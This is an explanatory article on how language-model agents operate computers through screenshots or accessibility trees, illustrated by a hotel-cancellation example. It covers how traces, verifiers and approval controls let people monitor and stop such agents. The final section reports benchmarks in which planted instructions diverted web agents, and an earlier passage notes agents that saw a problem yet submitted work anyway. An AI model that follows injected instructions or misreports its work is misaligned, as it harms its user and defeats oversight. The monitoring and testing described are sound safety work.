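# Ways of letting a language model use a computer, and how each can be monitored

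## How a language model operates a computer, and what monitoring it means

A computer-use agent is a language model connected to tools that let it operate software through the interfaces people use, or through lower-level ones. It clicks, types, scrolls and reads in browsers and desktop applications to complete a task a person described in words, such as filling in a form or moving figures into a spreadsheet. Developers use these agents mainly when no API (a documented way for one program to send requests to another) covers the job, and sometimes to test the visible interface itself.

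Programs that operate other programs through their screens are much older than language models. AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, a reference page that draws on talks at an engineering conference, traces their history to Eager, presented by Allen Cypher in 1990, which inferred repetitive procedures from a user's actions, and to Sikuli, a 2009 system from MIT whose scripts found buttons by their appearance. Those programs carried out procedures that someone had already demonstrated or written, whereas a computer-use agent chooses each action based on the current state of the screen or page. This lets it handle layouts that nobody anticipated, but it also means that nobody can learn its next action by reading a script.

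A language model operating a computer also fails fairly often. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks in desktop, phone and web software. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% on average across the platforms, compared with 77.3% for people who were new to the tasks. An agent that fails this often needs monitoring when it has access to someone's accounts, and how its developer built it determines what can be monitored.

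### The loop

Suppose a traveller has two bookings on a hotel website, one for March and one for April below it, and asks an agent to cancel the second. Each booking has a button labelled "Cancel booking", which opens a confirmation dialog.

A language model on its own cannot press anything. It takes in text and images and puts out text. The rest falls to the harness, the ordinary program around the model that captures observations, carries out actions and keeps the records. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's instructions for developers, Claude never connects to the machine directly: every screenshot and every click passes through the developer's own program. With the hotel task the exchange goes like this:

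1. The harness captures an observation, which is whatever the model will receive about the state of the software. Here it is a picture of the bookings page.
2. The harness sends the observation to the model, together with the task and some record of earlier steps.
3. The model replies with an action in a fixed format, for instance a left click 640 pixels from the left edge and 412 from the top.
4. The harness performs the click, waits for the page to settle and captures a new observation, which now includes the confirmation dialog.
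5. The cycle repeats until the model declares the task done or the run hits a limit.

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, compress this into one line:

a_t ∼ π(g, o_t, m_t)

Here g is the user's goal, o_t the observation at step t, m_t whatever the agent retains from earlier steps, and a_t the next action. π is the model's policy, its way of choosing an action from those inputs. The tilde means that the model draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same page can lead to a different click on another run. The harness may include only part of the history in m_t. Shen and colleagues, for example, gave their models the current screenshot and the three most recent steps.

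A step is one round of observation, decision and execution, and it can include more than one action. Claude can request a click, some typing and a new screenshot in a single reply; the harness runs them in order and skips the rest if one fails. OpenAI recommends in its developer guide that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs instead, which can contain loops and conditions. Either way, the model itself cannot react to anything that happens between the first and last actions in a step. For example, an agent could in principle click "Cancel booking" and then click where it expects the confirmation button to be, in the same step.

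A run normally ends when the model outputs a stop signal. In the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, the signal is DONE or FAIL; in the vendors' sample code, it is a reply that requests no further action. Otherwise, the run stops at a fixed limit, which is ten rounds by default in Anthropic's sample loop, twenty responses in OpenAI's, and 300 steps for the benchmark's single-platform tasks. The loop itself does not check whether the task is complete when the model outputs DONE. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result.

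### What the model receives

A screenshot is a picture of the screen, or of the visible part of a page, at one moment. In the hotel task, it would show two rows, two buttons and whatever else fits in the window, but not a booking further down the page.

The DOM, or Document Object Model, is a browser's internal tree of everything on a web page, including parts that are not visible. One of OpenAI's code samples builds a page about a parcel, with a line reading "Show pickup details" that a user can click to unfold. Before the click, a screenshot shows only that line, while the DOM already contains the locker number and the pickup code.

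An accessibility tree is the list of controls, with their roles, names and states, that an application provides to screen readers, which read interfaces aloud for blind users. When a developer uses Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the harness sends this tree to the model as lines of text with a reference for each element, so the hotel page might yield `button "Cancel booking" [ref_7]` and, further down, `button "Cancel booking" [ref_9]`. Desktop and phone systems have their own versions. As AI Engineer points out, the tree differs from both the screenshot and the DOM. It leaves out some elements, and the name it gives a control may not match what appears on screen.

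Whichever of these the model receives, it must turn an intended action such as "press Cancel" into the exact place or element to act on, a step called grounding. The result is a pair of coordinates if the model works from a screenshot, or a reference such as ref_9 if it works from the accessibility tree.

All three describe the interface. The persisted state, meaning what the hotel has saved in its database, can differ from all of them.

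### Perception, delivery and display

An agent can work from screenshots without any display that a person could look at. Developers choose separately what the model perceives, how the harness delivers its actions, and whether such a display exists.

A headless browser loads and lays out pages without opening a window on any display, but it can still produce a picture of the page on request. The parcel sample uses one. A script starts Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, through an automation library called Playwright, which opens no window unless the developer asks for one. The model gets screenshots of a page 1024 pixels wide and 768 high and responds with clicks at coordinates, but a person sitting at the computer would not see the page.

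A virtual display is a screen that exists only in memory, on which ordinary graphical programs can run. Anthropic's reference set-up uses one called Xvfb to run a small but complete Linux desktop with the Firefox browser. The set-up also includes a connection through which a person can view and operate the desktop.

In the reverse case, a person can see the browser window but the model receives no screenshots. Playwright's connector for language models works this way when a developer runs it with the browser window open. It sends the model accessibility listings and accepts element references in return. A script can also control a visible page through its DOM. In another of OpenAI's samples, the model receives the text of a visitor-badge form and the names of its two controls, and the script finds the field by its identifier and fills it in. Changing one launch setting would show that run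 in a visible window without changing what the model receives.

How a model perceives a computer can also vary independently of how its actions are delivered. In the approach OpenAI recommends for Astra, the model can look at screenshots and act by writing Python. Anthropic's browser tool accepts either a coordinate or an element reference for the same click, and Claude switches between them during a run, depending on what the page exposes. Shen and colleagues treat observation mode and action mode as separate settings in their benchmark, and ask anyone who reports results to state both.

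So "can a person watch it?" is a question about the display, and knowing that an agent is "vision-based" does not answer it.

### How the cancellation can go wrong

The easiest mistake is to cancel the March booking. The two buttons have the same label, shape and function, and only their position shows which booking each one cancels, so the model may understand the request and still click the button in the wrong row. Anthropic lists visually similar neighbours among the usual causes when Claude clicks the wrong element entirely, and Shen and colleagues include selecting a neighbouring button in their error taxonomy. The error is hard to notice because the dialog opens, the site confirms the cancellation and a booking disappears, just as they would after a correct click.

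Pressing "Cancel booking" opens a confirmation dialog, and if the agent stops there or moves to another page, the hotel does not cancel the booking. Some sites use a native dialog, which the browser draws itself. Nous Research's *Browser Automation*, the documentation for an agent called Hermes, describes how such a dialog blocks the page behind it. Other sites draw the dialog inside the page and move the keyboard focus into it, so a key press meant for the page goes to one of the dialog's buttons instead. The button labels can also mislead the agent, because in a dialog that offers "OK" and "Cancel", pressing "Cancel" keeps the booking.

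In the last failure, the screen shows a cancellation that the hotel never saved. The page might grey out the April row as soon as somebody confirms, before the server has accepted the request, and the request might then fail. Shen and colleagues call this a persistence error, one of the four most frequent error groups in their runs. It is worse here if the hotel saves the cancellation but the connection drops before the page can show it. An agent that reloads the page and tries again may find only the "Cancel booking" button for March and cancel that booking by mistake.

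### What monitoring has to provide

Monitoring covers human observation, failure detection and control. A design can be strong on one of them and useless on another. For example, if a live view of the screen has no stop button, a person can watch the model cancel the wrong booking but can't stop it.

Human observation means that a person can follow what the agent is doing or reconstruct it later. The person can use a display stream, which continuously transmits the agent's screen, or a trace, which is the stored record of a run. In *OS-Omni* the trace holds a screenshot for each step, the model's reply with its short comment on the situation, the status the harness reported, and the final evaluation. Traces differ a good deal in what they hold. The Claude models that support Anthropic's current tool leave out the text of their reasoning by default, so a developer who wants a summary in the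 log has to request one. With good human observation, the traveller would see the same page as the model at the same moment, with the target of the next click marked, and could recognise it as March before anyone confirms anything. After the run, somebody who had not been watching could use the trace to find the step where it went wrong.

Failure detection is the same job done by software. A monitor judges a run while it is under way, and a verifier judges afterwards whether the agent completed the task. Both should catch the three errors above, raise few false alarms, and use evidence other than the agent's own report. The parcel sample contains a very small verifier. After the run, the script inspects the page and raises an error if the details are still folded away, whatever the model has answered. For a hotel booking, the hotel's records are stronger evidence than the page, so Shen and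 colleagues built their evaluators to read the saved records. A verifier also has to check more than the item in the request. On their simulated travel site, one agent made five confirmed bookings, as the task required, but duplicated one and left out another. Likewise, a verifier that checks only whether April was cancelled would pass a run that also cancelled March.

Control is the power to limit a run in advance, to hold an action until somebody approves it, to stop the agent, or to take over the mouse and keyboard. Its value depends on when it is used. In the hotel task, everything before the confirming click is reversible, so a good design lets a person or a rule intervene at that point and has the harness refuse the click whatever the model requests. Intervention also has to work within a batch of actions. One reply can contain a whole multi-step operation, so Anthropic tells developers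 who want human approval to check before each action. Stopping the agent should also prevent queued inputs from running and let the person know what the agent had already finished, but it doesn't undo a booking. As AI Engineer notes, reversing a completed action takes a new action, which can fail or cost money, and by then the hotel may have let the room to someone else.

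## Working from pictures of the screen

The most general way to build a computer-use agent is to send the model a picture of the screen and accept mouse and keyboard actions in return. This needs no special support from the software, because a hotel website, an old accounting package and a phone app all draw something on a screen and respond to clicks or taps. Shen and colleagues made screenshots alone the main setting of their benchmark because every platform they test can supply them, whereas accessibility trees depend on the platform and the application and can be incomplete or missing.

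Working from screenshots also makes the agent easier to monitor, because anyone can open the pictures the model was given. A traveller who wonders why the agent clicked where it did can look at the same two rows and two buttons. How much this helps depends on which screenshots the harness takes and keeps.

### From the display to the click

The harness first asks the operating system or the browser for an image of the current screen, which is often too large to send to the model. Anthropic's sample code shrinks it by the factor

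s = min(1, 1568 / L, √(1,150,000 / (W × H)))

where W and H are the width and height of the display in pixels and L is the longer of the two. In words, the longer side may not exceed 1,568 pixels and the whole picture may not exceed 1.15 million. A display of 2560 by 1440 pixels gives s ≈ 0.56 and a picture of 1429 by 804. Anthropic suggests 1280 by 720 for general desktop work, and at that size s is exactly 0.5.

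The model gives coordinates in the pixels of the picture it received, so the harness has to divide them by s before it moves the mouse. Suppose s is 0.5 and the "Cancel booking" button for April is centred at (640, 412) in the smaller picture. The model asks for a left click at that point, and the harness clicks at (1280, 824) on the real display.

Converting a click's position from a half-size picture to the display also doubles any error in it. If the model aims 8 pixels too low in the picture, the click lands 16 pixels too low on the display. A button 48 pixels high on the display is 24 high in the picture, so a click aimed at its centre can be off by up to 12 picture pixels and still hit it. An icon 20 pixels across shrinks to 10, so an error of 6 misses it. Shrinking also merges every four display pixels into one, so small text may become unreadable.

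These numbers also help explain the wrong-booking error. If the March button is 60 pixels above the April one in the picture, a model aiming for April would have to aim at least 48 pixels too high to hit March by accident. A model that cancelled the March booking therefore probably chose the wrong row, in which case more precise aim would not have prevented the error.

A harness that doesn't convert the coordinates would instead click at (640, 412) on the large display, far up and to the left of the button. Anthropic gives this as the likely cause when clicks are consistently off in one direction, and warns that Apple's Retina displays need their own correction because they use two physical pixels for each nominal one. The bug is fairly easy to find because it shifts every click by the same rule.

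### The tools that Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Anthropic's computer toolset of August 2026 has 17 actions. Thirteen operate the mouse or keyboard: five kinds of click, moving the pointer, dragging, pressing the mouse button, releasing it, scrolling, typing text, pressing keys and holding a key down. The other four let the model wait, get the pointer's position, take a screenshot or zoom.

The tool can zoom to recover detail lost when the screenshot was shrunk. The model specifies a rectangle in the screenshot, and the harness captures that part of the display again at full resolution. For an area of 320 by 180 pixels around the April row, the harness returns the original 640 by 360 display pixels, four times as many. Zooming helps the model read the row and recognise the target, but the model still gives its next click in the coordinates of the full screenshot.

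OpenAI's computer tool has nine actions: click, double click, drag, move, scroll, key press, type, wait and screenshot. It has no zoom. OpenAI instead tells developers to send screenshots at their original resolution or, if they shrink the screenshots, to map the model's coordinates back to the original size. Each request from the model contains an ordered list of actions. The harness carries out those it permits and returns one screenshot at the end. A request arrives with the status "completed", which could mislead somebody reading a log. The status means only that the model has finished writing the request, and the harness may not have carried out any of the actions yet.

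OpenAI's parcel sample also shows how a developer can check the clicks of an agent that works from pictures. The harness looks up the bounds of the one permitted control on the page and blocks any click outside them. It checks again just before clicking, in case the page has moved. A hotel version could block every click outside the April row. The model would still see only pictures, but the harness would need to read the page's structure, so this protection isn't available for every application the agent can operate.

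### Several actions for one picture

Anthropic estimates that each screenshot adds roughly 1,000 to 1,800 input tokens (the units of text or image data that a model processes and developers pay for). Sending a screenshot after every click is slow and expensive, so both tools allow batches of actions. In Anthropic's format, only a screenshot or a zoom has to return an image. For nearly every other action, the harness can return "OK".

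That "OK" means only that the harness delivered the input. A click on an empty part of the page also returns "OK", and so does a click on the March button. The rule that halts a batch after a failed action doesn't help in either case, because the harness counts both clicks as successful.

If the agent cancels the hotel booking one action at a time, the harness captures three pictures: the bookings page, the confirmation dialog, and the page after the cancellation. In a batch, the model could instead request both clicks and a final screenshot after seeing only the bookings page. With the logging function in Anthropic's sample code, the record of that step would look roughly like this:

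```
Action: left_click, Params: {'coordinate': [640, 412]}, Result: clicked at (640, 412)
Action: left_click, Params: {'coordinate': [760, 450]}, Result: clicked at (760, 450)
Action: screenshot, Params: {}, Result: [image]
```

The clicks alone don't identify a booking. A reviewer with the first screenshot can mark the point (640, 412) on it to see which row was clicked, provided the page hadn't moved before the click. No screenshot shows the dialog that received the second click, because it opened and closed between two screenshots. Neither the model nor the reviewer saw its text, which might have been "Cancel your stay in March?" Comparing the first and last screenshots would show that the wrong booking was gone, but only after the hotel had cancelled it.

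The number of missing frames depends on the model. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, introduces a benchmark of long desktop tasks. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8 with batching averaged 481.8 tool calls per task in 103 steps, or between four and five calls per observation. GPT-5.5 averaged 149.8 calls in about 95 steps. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model built for computer use that executed 248.2 actions in 218.9 steps on the same benchmark, so most of its steps probably contained a single action.

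Batching may also improve results, which gives developers a reason to leave it on. Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the tasks without batching and 20.6% with it, and the older Opus 4.7 went from 13.9% to 18.2%. On a benchmark of 108 tasks, these are differences of about two and five tasks, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Developers can avoid these gaps in the record. A harness can save a screenshot after every action and send the model only the last one. Saving them all takes storage and a little time but no tokens. A developer can also turn off batching in Anthropic's tool with one setting. For long runs, on models that allow it, Anthropic suggests keeping the last three screenshots in the conversation and clearing out older ones every 25 turns. The trace can still include every screenshot, since they are stored on the developer's side, but only if the developer writes the harness to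 keep them.

### How well these agents do

The original *OSWorld* benchmark, which XLANG Lab released in April 2024, set agents short tasks in real desktop software. People completed about 72% of them. The best model completed 12%, and grounding was one of its main difficulties. XLANG Lab announced a revised edition in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* in July 2025, and current models do better on it than people did on the original.

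Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the official results and has a category for models that receive no accessibility tree and have no separate channel for writing code. On 1 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in that category and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%. Each figure comes from a single run with a limit of 100 steps per task. The best result on the full board, which also includes systems with those aids, was 90.2%. The human figure of 72% dates from the 2024 version of the tasks, so it is only roughly comparable. The tasks are also short, and XLANG Lab puts the median human time at about two minutes.

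OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, is much harder. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expenses claim using receipts, bank records, an earlier report and an email that may arrive halfway through. The 1.6 hours measures only the length of the task, and XLANG Lab gives no human success rate to compare agents with.

The benchmark has two scores, full completion and partial credit, which can differ by a factor of two or more for the same run. Evaluators check the final state of each task against an average of about 27 checkpoints. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes another agent tested on these tasks, defines full completion as the share of tasks with a final score of 1, and partial credit as the average score over all 108 tasks. An agent that did nine tenths of every task would get 90% on partial credit and 0% on full completion. Epoch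 AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts full completion, while Steel.dev, a browser-infrastructure company with its own tracker, ranks systems by partial credit. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it quoted a score of 72.6%, which Steel.dev identifies as partial credit on a subset of the benchmark.

The most recent results come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, as it stood in November 2026. Snorkel AI is a data company that helped build the benchmark.

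| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Source and conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0*, June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0*, June 2026 |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | *Qwen-CUA*, August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI, highest row |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI, another row at the same effort |
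| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev, from Anthropic's own run with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | Steel.dev, from OpenAI's own run on the offline subset |

Snorkel AI does not explain why Claude Opus 5 appears twice with results 13 points apart. The results may come from different releases of the benchmark, one in June and one in August, which according to Steel.dev differ in both tasks and grading. We therefore can't tell from the table which model is best. The highest full-completion score roughly doubled between June and November, but even the best listed run left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

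These numbers are also hard to read as scores for screen-only agents. XLANG Lab gave every model in its June runs screenshots as input, but the agents often bypassed the visible interface. Across the models it analysed, 27.4% of actions were clicks and 24.7% were terminal commands. GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget on code, APIs and file operations. Screenshots are an incomplete record of runs in which the agent acts outside the visible interface.

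The benchmark by Shen and colleagues is a closer test, because its desktop harness allows mouse and keyboard input and blocks shell commands. Its results vary widely by platform. On Linux, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon completed between 85.4% and 95.8% of the tasks, compared with 74.6% for people. The best model completed 41.7% on iPhones, compared with 75.2% for people, and 54.2% on Macs, compared with 79.8%. Each platform has only 48 tasks, so one task moves a score by about two points, but that doesn't explain gaps of 25 points or more. An agent that works from pictures can attempt nearly any application, as its builders say, but its reliability on one system is poor evidence of its reliability on another.

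### Missed targets and hidden state

Working from a picture has two obvious costs: the model can misjudge where something is, and it can't see anything outside the frame.

Better models have greatly reduced the first problem. XLANG Lab concluded from its June runs that agents now fail mainly because they lose track of constraints, guess when they should ask the user, and skip checks, rather than because they struggle with basic control of the interface. Shen and colleagues still list visual grounding among the four most frequent groups of errors, which includes choosing wrong spreadsheet cells and stale menu items as well as neighbouring buttons. The two findings are compatible because the agents in XLANG Lab's runs could often avoid a fiddly control by typing a command, while those of Shen and colleagues had to click or tap it, sometimes in dense diagrams or phone settings.

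Besides zooming, developers can draw labels over the candidate controls in the screenshot so that the model can refer to a labelled region, a technique called Set-of-Mark. Shen and colleagues support it but report such runs separately, because the labels change what the model sees. They note that the labels can clutter the picture or lead the model towards irrelevant regions. On the hotel page, both buttons would get a label, and the model would still have to work out which one belongs to April.

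Labels and zoom don't help the model see anything outside the screenshot. If the hotel prints its cancellation fee below the visible part of the page, the model has to scroll down to find it and may have no reason to. A larger browser window would bring the fee into view, but the harness would then have to shrink the picture further to stay within the size limit. In longer tasks, the missing information may be in another application. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, agents had to prepare purchase orders while new team-chat messages changed the rules, and they stuck with decisions based on the old rules.

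The usual advice is to check the screen after each action. Anthropic suggests instructing Claude to take a screenshot after every step, state what it shows and whether the step succeeded, and continue only after confirming the result. Checking every step loses much of the speed that batching provides, but it gives a reviewer more information, since the trace contains a screenshot and a sentence for each step.

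It is less clear whether re-checking makes the agent more reliable. In XLANG Lab's runs, Opus 4.8 finished slightly fewer tasks when it could make only one call per step than when it could batch them. That isn't a clean test of re-checking, because the batched runs also contained more than twice as many calls. But XLANG Lab also found that some agents noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway, and that every model spent less than 7% of its budget on recovering from errors and repairing them. In the hotel task, an agent that looked again would catch a confirmation dialog it had left open. It could easily miss a cancellation that the website displayed but never saved, because the new screenshot would look correct.

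## Working from the structure of the page or application

The browser keeps a record of every button on a page, including its label and the part of the page it belongs to. The harness can pass this record to the model as text, so the model doesn't have to find the "Cancel booking" button in a screenshot. The model picks the button from the record, and the browser works out where it is. The harness has no coordinates to convert, so a conversion error can't make the click miss.

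Playwright's *Snapshots*, a page of documentation for the connector described earlier, makes a strong case for this design. According to the page, a model can identify an element exactly by its reference instead of guessing coordinates, text uses fewer tokens than images, and a model that can't process images can still do the work. For monitoring, the main advantage is a readable log. An entry such as "click button Cancel booking, 18–20 April" makes sense on its own, whereas a click at (640, 412) makes sense only next to the right screenshot. The claim about precision mostly holds up, but the claim about token use often doesn't, and the log's usefulness depends on the labels that the website's developers wrote.

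### From the page to the click

A browser receives a web page as HTML, a text format, and turns it into the DOM. Both can be very long, so the accessibility tree is a natural place for a harness to start. *WebArena* (2023), an early benchmark of web tasks, describes this tree as the part of the DOM that matters for displaying the page's contents. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)", which takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few in the accessibility tree.

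The harness has to let the page's scripts run before it captures the accessibility tree, because many sites fetch their content only after the page opens. Cloudflare's */accessibilityTree*, the manual for a hosted service that returns the tree of a web page, specifies that the browser captures the tree after the scripts have run. On the hotel's site, a tree captured too early might contain no bookings.

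The tree of a real page is still long, so the harness prunes it. *WebCanvas* (2024), another benchmark, filters elements by type, by whether they are visible and usable, and by text or image content. Anthropic's browser tool filters mainly by visibility and depth. Unless Claude specifies otherwise, the tool returns the visible elements down to 15 levels of the tree. Anthropic also tells developers to cut the text off at 50,000 characters.

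The harness then gives each remaining element a reference and keeps a table that links each reference to an element in the browser. For the hotel page, the result might be:

```
heading "Your bookings" [ref_4]
list [ref_5]
  listitem "14–16 March, double room"
    link "View details" [ref_6]
    button "Cancel booking" [ref_7]
  listitem "18–20 April, double room"
    link "View details" [ref_8]
    button "Cancel booking" [ref_9]
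```

The two buttons have the same role and name, and their references are different but arbitrary numbers. The model can match each button to its booking by the indentation, which places ref_9 inside the item dated 18–20 April. Playwright's own sample has the same problem. Its to-do list contains two checkboxes named "Toggle Todo", which differ only in the text next to them, "Buy groceries" or "Water flowers".

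Pruning can remove exactly this information. Claude can save tokens by asking for interactive elements only, and the hotel page then shrinks to:

```
link "View details" [ref_6]
button "Cancel booking" [ref_7]
link "View details" [ref_8]
button "Cancel booking" [ref_9]
```

The listing leaves out the dates because they were plain text. The model can use the order of the lines to follow "cancel the second booking" but not "cancel the April one", and neither the model nor a reviewer could use this listing to check the date before the click. The hotel's developers could prevent this by giving each button a full name, such as "Cancel booking, 18–20 April", which would also help blind customers.

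Once the model has chosen ref_9, the harness looks up the element and has the automation library click it. The library may raise an error instead of clicking. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) classified the errors that Playwright raised when agents attempted web tasks, which include attempts to use an element that is missing, hidden, disabled or behind another element. In each of these cases, a coordinate click would have hit whatever was at that point. But a successful click on the wrong row still returns a success message, just as it does for an agent that works from pictures.

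An agent restricted to references also has to read the page again before it can confirm an action. It can only use references it has received, and the button in the confirmation dialog normally gets one after the dialog opens. The trace will therefore contain the text of the dialog. An agent can skip this step if it has other ways to act on the page. For example, Playwright accepts a description of an element in place of a reference, and Claude can press Enter or click at coordinates in the same batch.

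### What the log contains

Anthropic suggests a short acknowledgement for each click, such as "Clicked element ref_2". That is no more readable than a pair of coordinates unless the harness also saves the listing that the reference came from. It is better to write the name and the surrounding item into the log at the time of the click:

```
Action: left_click, Target: ref_9, button "Cancel booking" in "18–20 April", Result: clicked
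```

Somebody could scan a hundred lines like this and find a mistaken cancellation without opening any pictures. A rule in the harness could also hold any click on a button with "cancel" or "confirm" in its name until the traveller approves it, and the harness wouldn't need to recognise the button in an image.

A program can also easily compare text listings from before and after the cancellation, and the missing lines show which booking disappeared. Enomoto and colleagues used such differences to shorten the history they gave to the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received an average of 39,011 input tokens per step when given the nine previous observations in full, and 13,670 when given only the changes. It completed 58.8% of tasks in both cases.

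### Headless browsers

A model that works from text needs no picture, so its developer can run the browser headless. The browser still does nearly all its usual work. It fetches the page, runs the scripts, applies the style sheets and calculates each element's position and size, which it needs to determine which elements are visible and which overlap. It can also draw the page. Cloudflare (2026) offers a single request that returns HTML, a simplified text version and a screenshot of the same page.

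A headless browser has no window frame, address bar or second application for the agent to use. It also doesn't need the display server, window manager and desktop panel that Anthropic's reference set-up uses to run Firefox on a virtual display. The harness has to replace the missing parts that the agent needs. In Anthropic's browser tool, the harness reports the open tabs to Claude as text and, if the developer allows uploads, attaches files directly to the form instead of operating the system's file chooser.

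Running several agents in parallel takes less memory and computing time with headless browsers than with desktops. A desktop normally has one mouse pointer and one keyboard focus, so two agents sharing it would interfere with each other, and each agent needs its own desktop. An automation library can send input straight to a particular page, so one headless browser can serve several agents in separate sessions with separate logins. The pages use about as much memory and computing time as they would in a window, but no desktops have to run beside them.

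The lack of a visible window also means that nobody can watch the agent work by default. A developer can have the harness save or transmit images of the page, but otherwise the trace of a text-only run doesn't record what the page looked like.

### Anthropic's browser tool

Anthropic offers a browser tool, separate from its computer toolset, for tasks that stay inside web pages. It has 27 actions on by default, including the screenshots and coordinate clicks found in the computer toolset. The actions it adds work on the page's structure, so Claude can read all or one branch of the page's tree of elements, search for an element by description and get up to 20 matches, and set a form field's value without typing into it.

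References expire when the tab moves to another page or the page changes substantially. If Claude uses an old one, the harness should return an error so that Claude reads the page again. Anthropic also warns developers not to renumber elements while Claude may still be using the old numbers. Suppose the traveller cancels March by hand during the run and the harness renumbers the shorter page, so that ref_7 now refers to April. A click meant for March would then cancel April without an error.

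One of four optional actions lets Claude read the browser's network requests and their statuses. If the hotel's page greyed out the April row but the server rejected the cancellation, this list could show the failed request, which neither a screenshot nor the accessibility tree would. Anthropic leaves the action off by default because not every automation library can supply the list, and because the list gives Claude more content that the page controls. Anthropic also tells developers to remove secrets such as access tokens from the list before passing it on.

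### Desktop applications

macOS and Windows provide similar trees for desktop applications, through the Accessibility interface and UI Automation respectively. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes an open-source set of tools that lets existing agents use these trees, mainly on Macs. If an application lists a button with a "press" action, Tactile triggers that action directly, without clicking at a point on the screen. If the tree has no useful entry, Tactile looks for the button's text with OCR (software that recognises text in images) and clicks there. For anything else, such as the timeline in a video editor, the agent has to work from the image of the screen.

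Desktop trees also need filtering. Liu and colleagues recorded an agent scheduling a meeting in Zoom. The first window gave 52 candidates after filtering. Later snapshots contained 412 elements once the scheduling dialog opened and 468 with the date picker open. Tactile shows the model a shortened list and saves the full one, so if the agent picks the wrong control, a reviewer can tell whether the right one was missing from the tree, removed by the filter, or shown to the model but not chosen.

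Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attempted Mac tasks with and without Tactile, with a limit of 100 steps. It completed 41.1% of the tasks alone and 50.0% with Tactile. In applications with useful accessibility data, the score rose from 45.2% to 55.3%, and in applications without it, from 27.8% to 33.3%. The percentages imply only about 36 tasks in the second group, so the gain there was roughly two tasks.

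In a further test of four agents, Liu and colleagues took the best result for each task from three settings, one of which was the agent without Tactile. A score chosen this way can't fall below the baseline, and luck alone would push it up. They call the score an upper bound, and the gains of 2 to 11 points are best read as upper bounds too.

### What a listing costs

Text can use more tokens than a screenshot. In tests by Enomoto and colleagues, GPT-5.1 received an average of 6,720 input tokens per step when it worked from the accessibility tree, and 56,653 when it worked from raw HTML. Including a screenshot with the accessibility tree added only about 700 tokens, for a total of 7,446. Playwright's developers, by contrast, rate text as low in token use and screenshots as high.

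In their survey, Bai and colleagues cite Aguvis, an agent that works from screenshots and uses 1,196 input tokens per step, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for text-based agents. They also report that the DOM of a single page can reach 800,000 tokens.

A heavily pruned listing of a simple page probably uses fewer tokens than a screenshot, as Anthropic says is often the case. Among the systems that Bai and colleagues describe, FocusAgent selects the lines relevant to the task and stays under 2,000 tokens. Prune4Web has the model write a small filtering program, which in some examples cuts more than 500 candidate elements to fewer than 20. But selecting the lines may take a call to another model, which adds cost and delay. Declaring Anthropic's browser tool also adds about 6,600 tokens to a request, several times as many as a screenshot uses.

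### How the types of observation compare

Four studies each varied the observations while keeping the model and tasks the same. In two of them, the tasks contained planted instructions to divert the agent, so completing a task could also require ignoring them. *ProjGuard* (Contreras, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about a monitor, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on desktop tasks. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash about 105 times per condition on a copy of Google Calendar.

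The other two studies used ordinary tasks with a limit of 15 steps. In *A11y-Compressor*, Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on 358 tasks from the original OSWorld and counted a task as complete if either of two attempts succeeded. Enomoto and colleagues used 330 office tasks, such as ordering equipment and filling in forms, on the ServiceNow platform.

| Model | Screenshot | Tree | Tree and screenshot | Other | Source |
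| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.0% | not tested | 59.0% | 56.4% (Set-of-Mark) | Contreras and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5% | not tested | 68.0% | 56.4% (Set-of-Mark) | Contreras and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not reported | 12.5% | 8.6% | | Korgul and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.0% | 15.6% | not tested | 20.7% (compressed tree) | Takeshita and colleagues |
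| GPT-5.1, high effort | not tested | 55.8% | 59.7% | 73.3% (HTML) | Enomoto and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | 52.4% | 53.6% | 67.0% (HTML) | Enomoto and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | not tested | 46.4% | not tested | 27.6% (HTML) | Enomoto and colleagues |

Only figures from the same study are comparable. In the ProjGuard test, adding the tree to the screenshot made no difference to GPT-5.2's score but raised Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5 points. Completion rates in the paper's main experiment varied by 3 to 4 points between subsets of tasks, so a 6.5-point gain on one model is only suggestive. The test also had no condition with the tree alone, so it doesn't show whether the tree could replace the screenshot.

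Korgul and colleagues found no significant difference between the tree alone and the tree with a screenshot, either in completed tasks or in how often the planted text diverted the agent (8.7% and 10.5% of runs). But the agent completed only 13 tasks in one condition and 9 in the other. With so few successes, the test could easily have missed a difference of ten points. They also report trying screenshots, trees and HTML separately and in combination and seeing very small differences, but give figures only for these two conditions.

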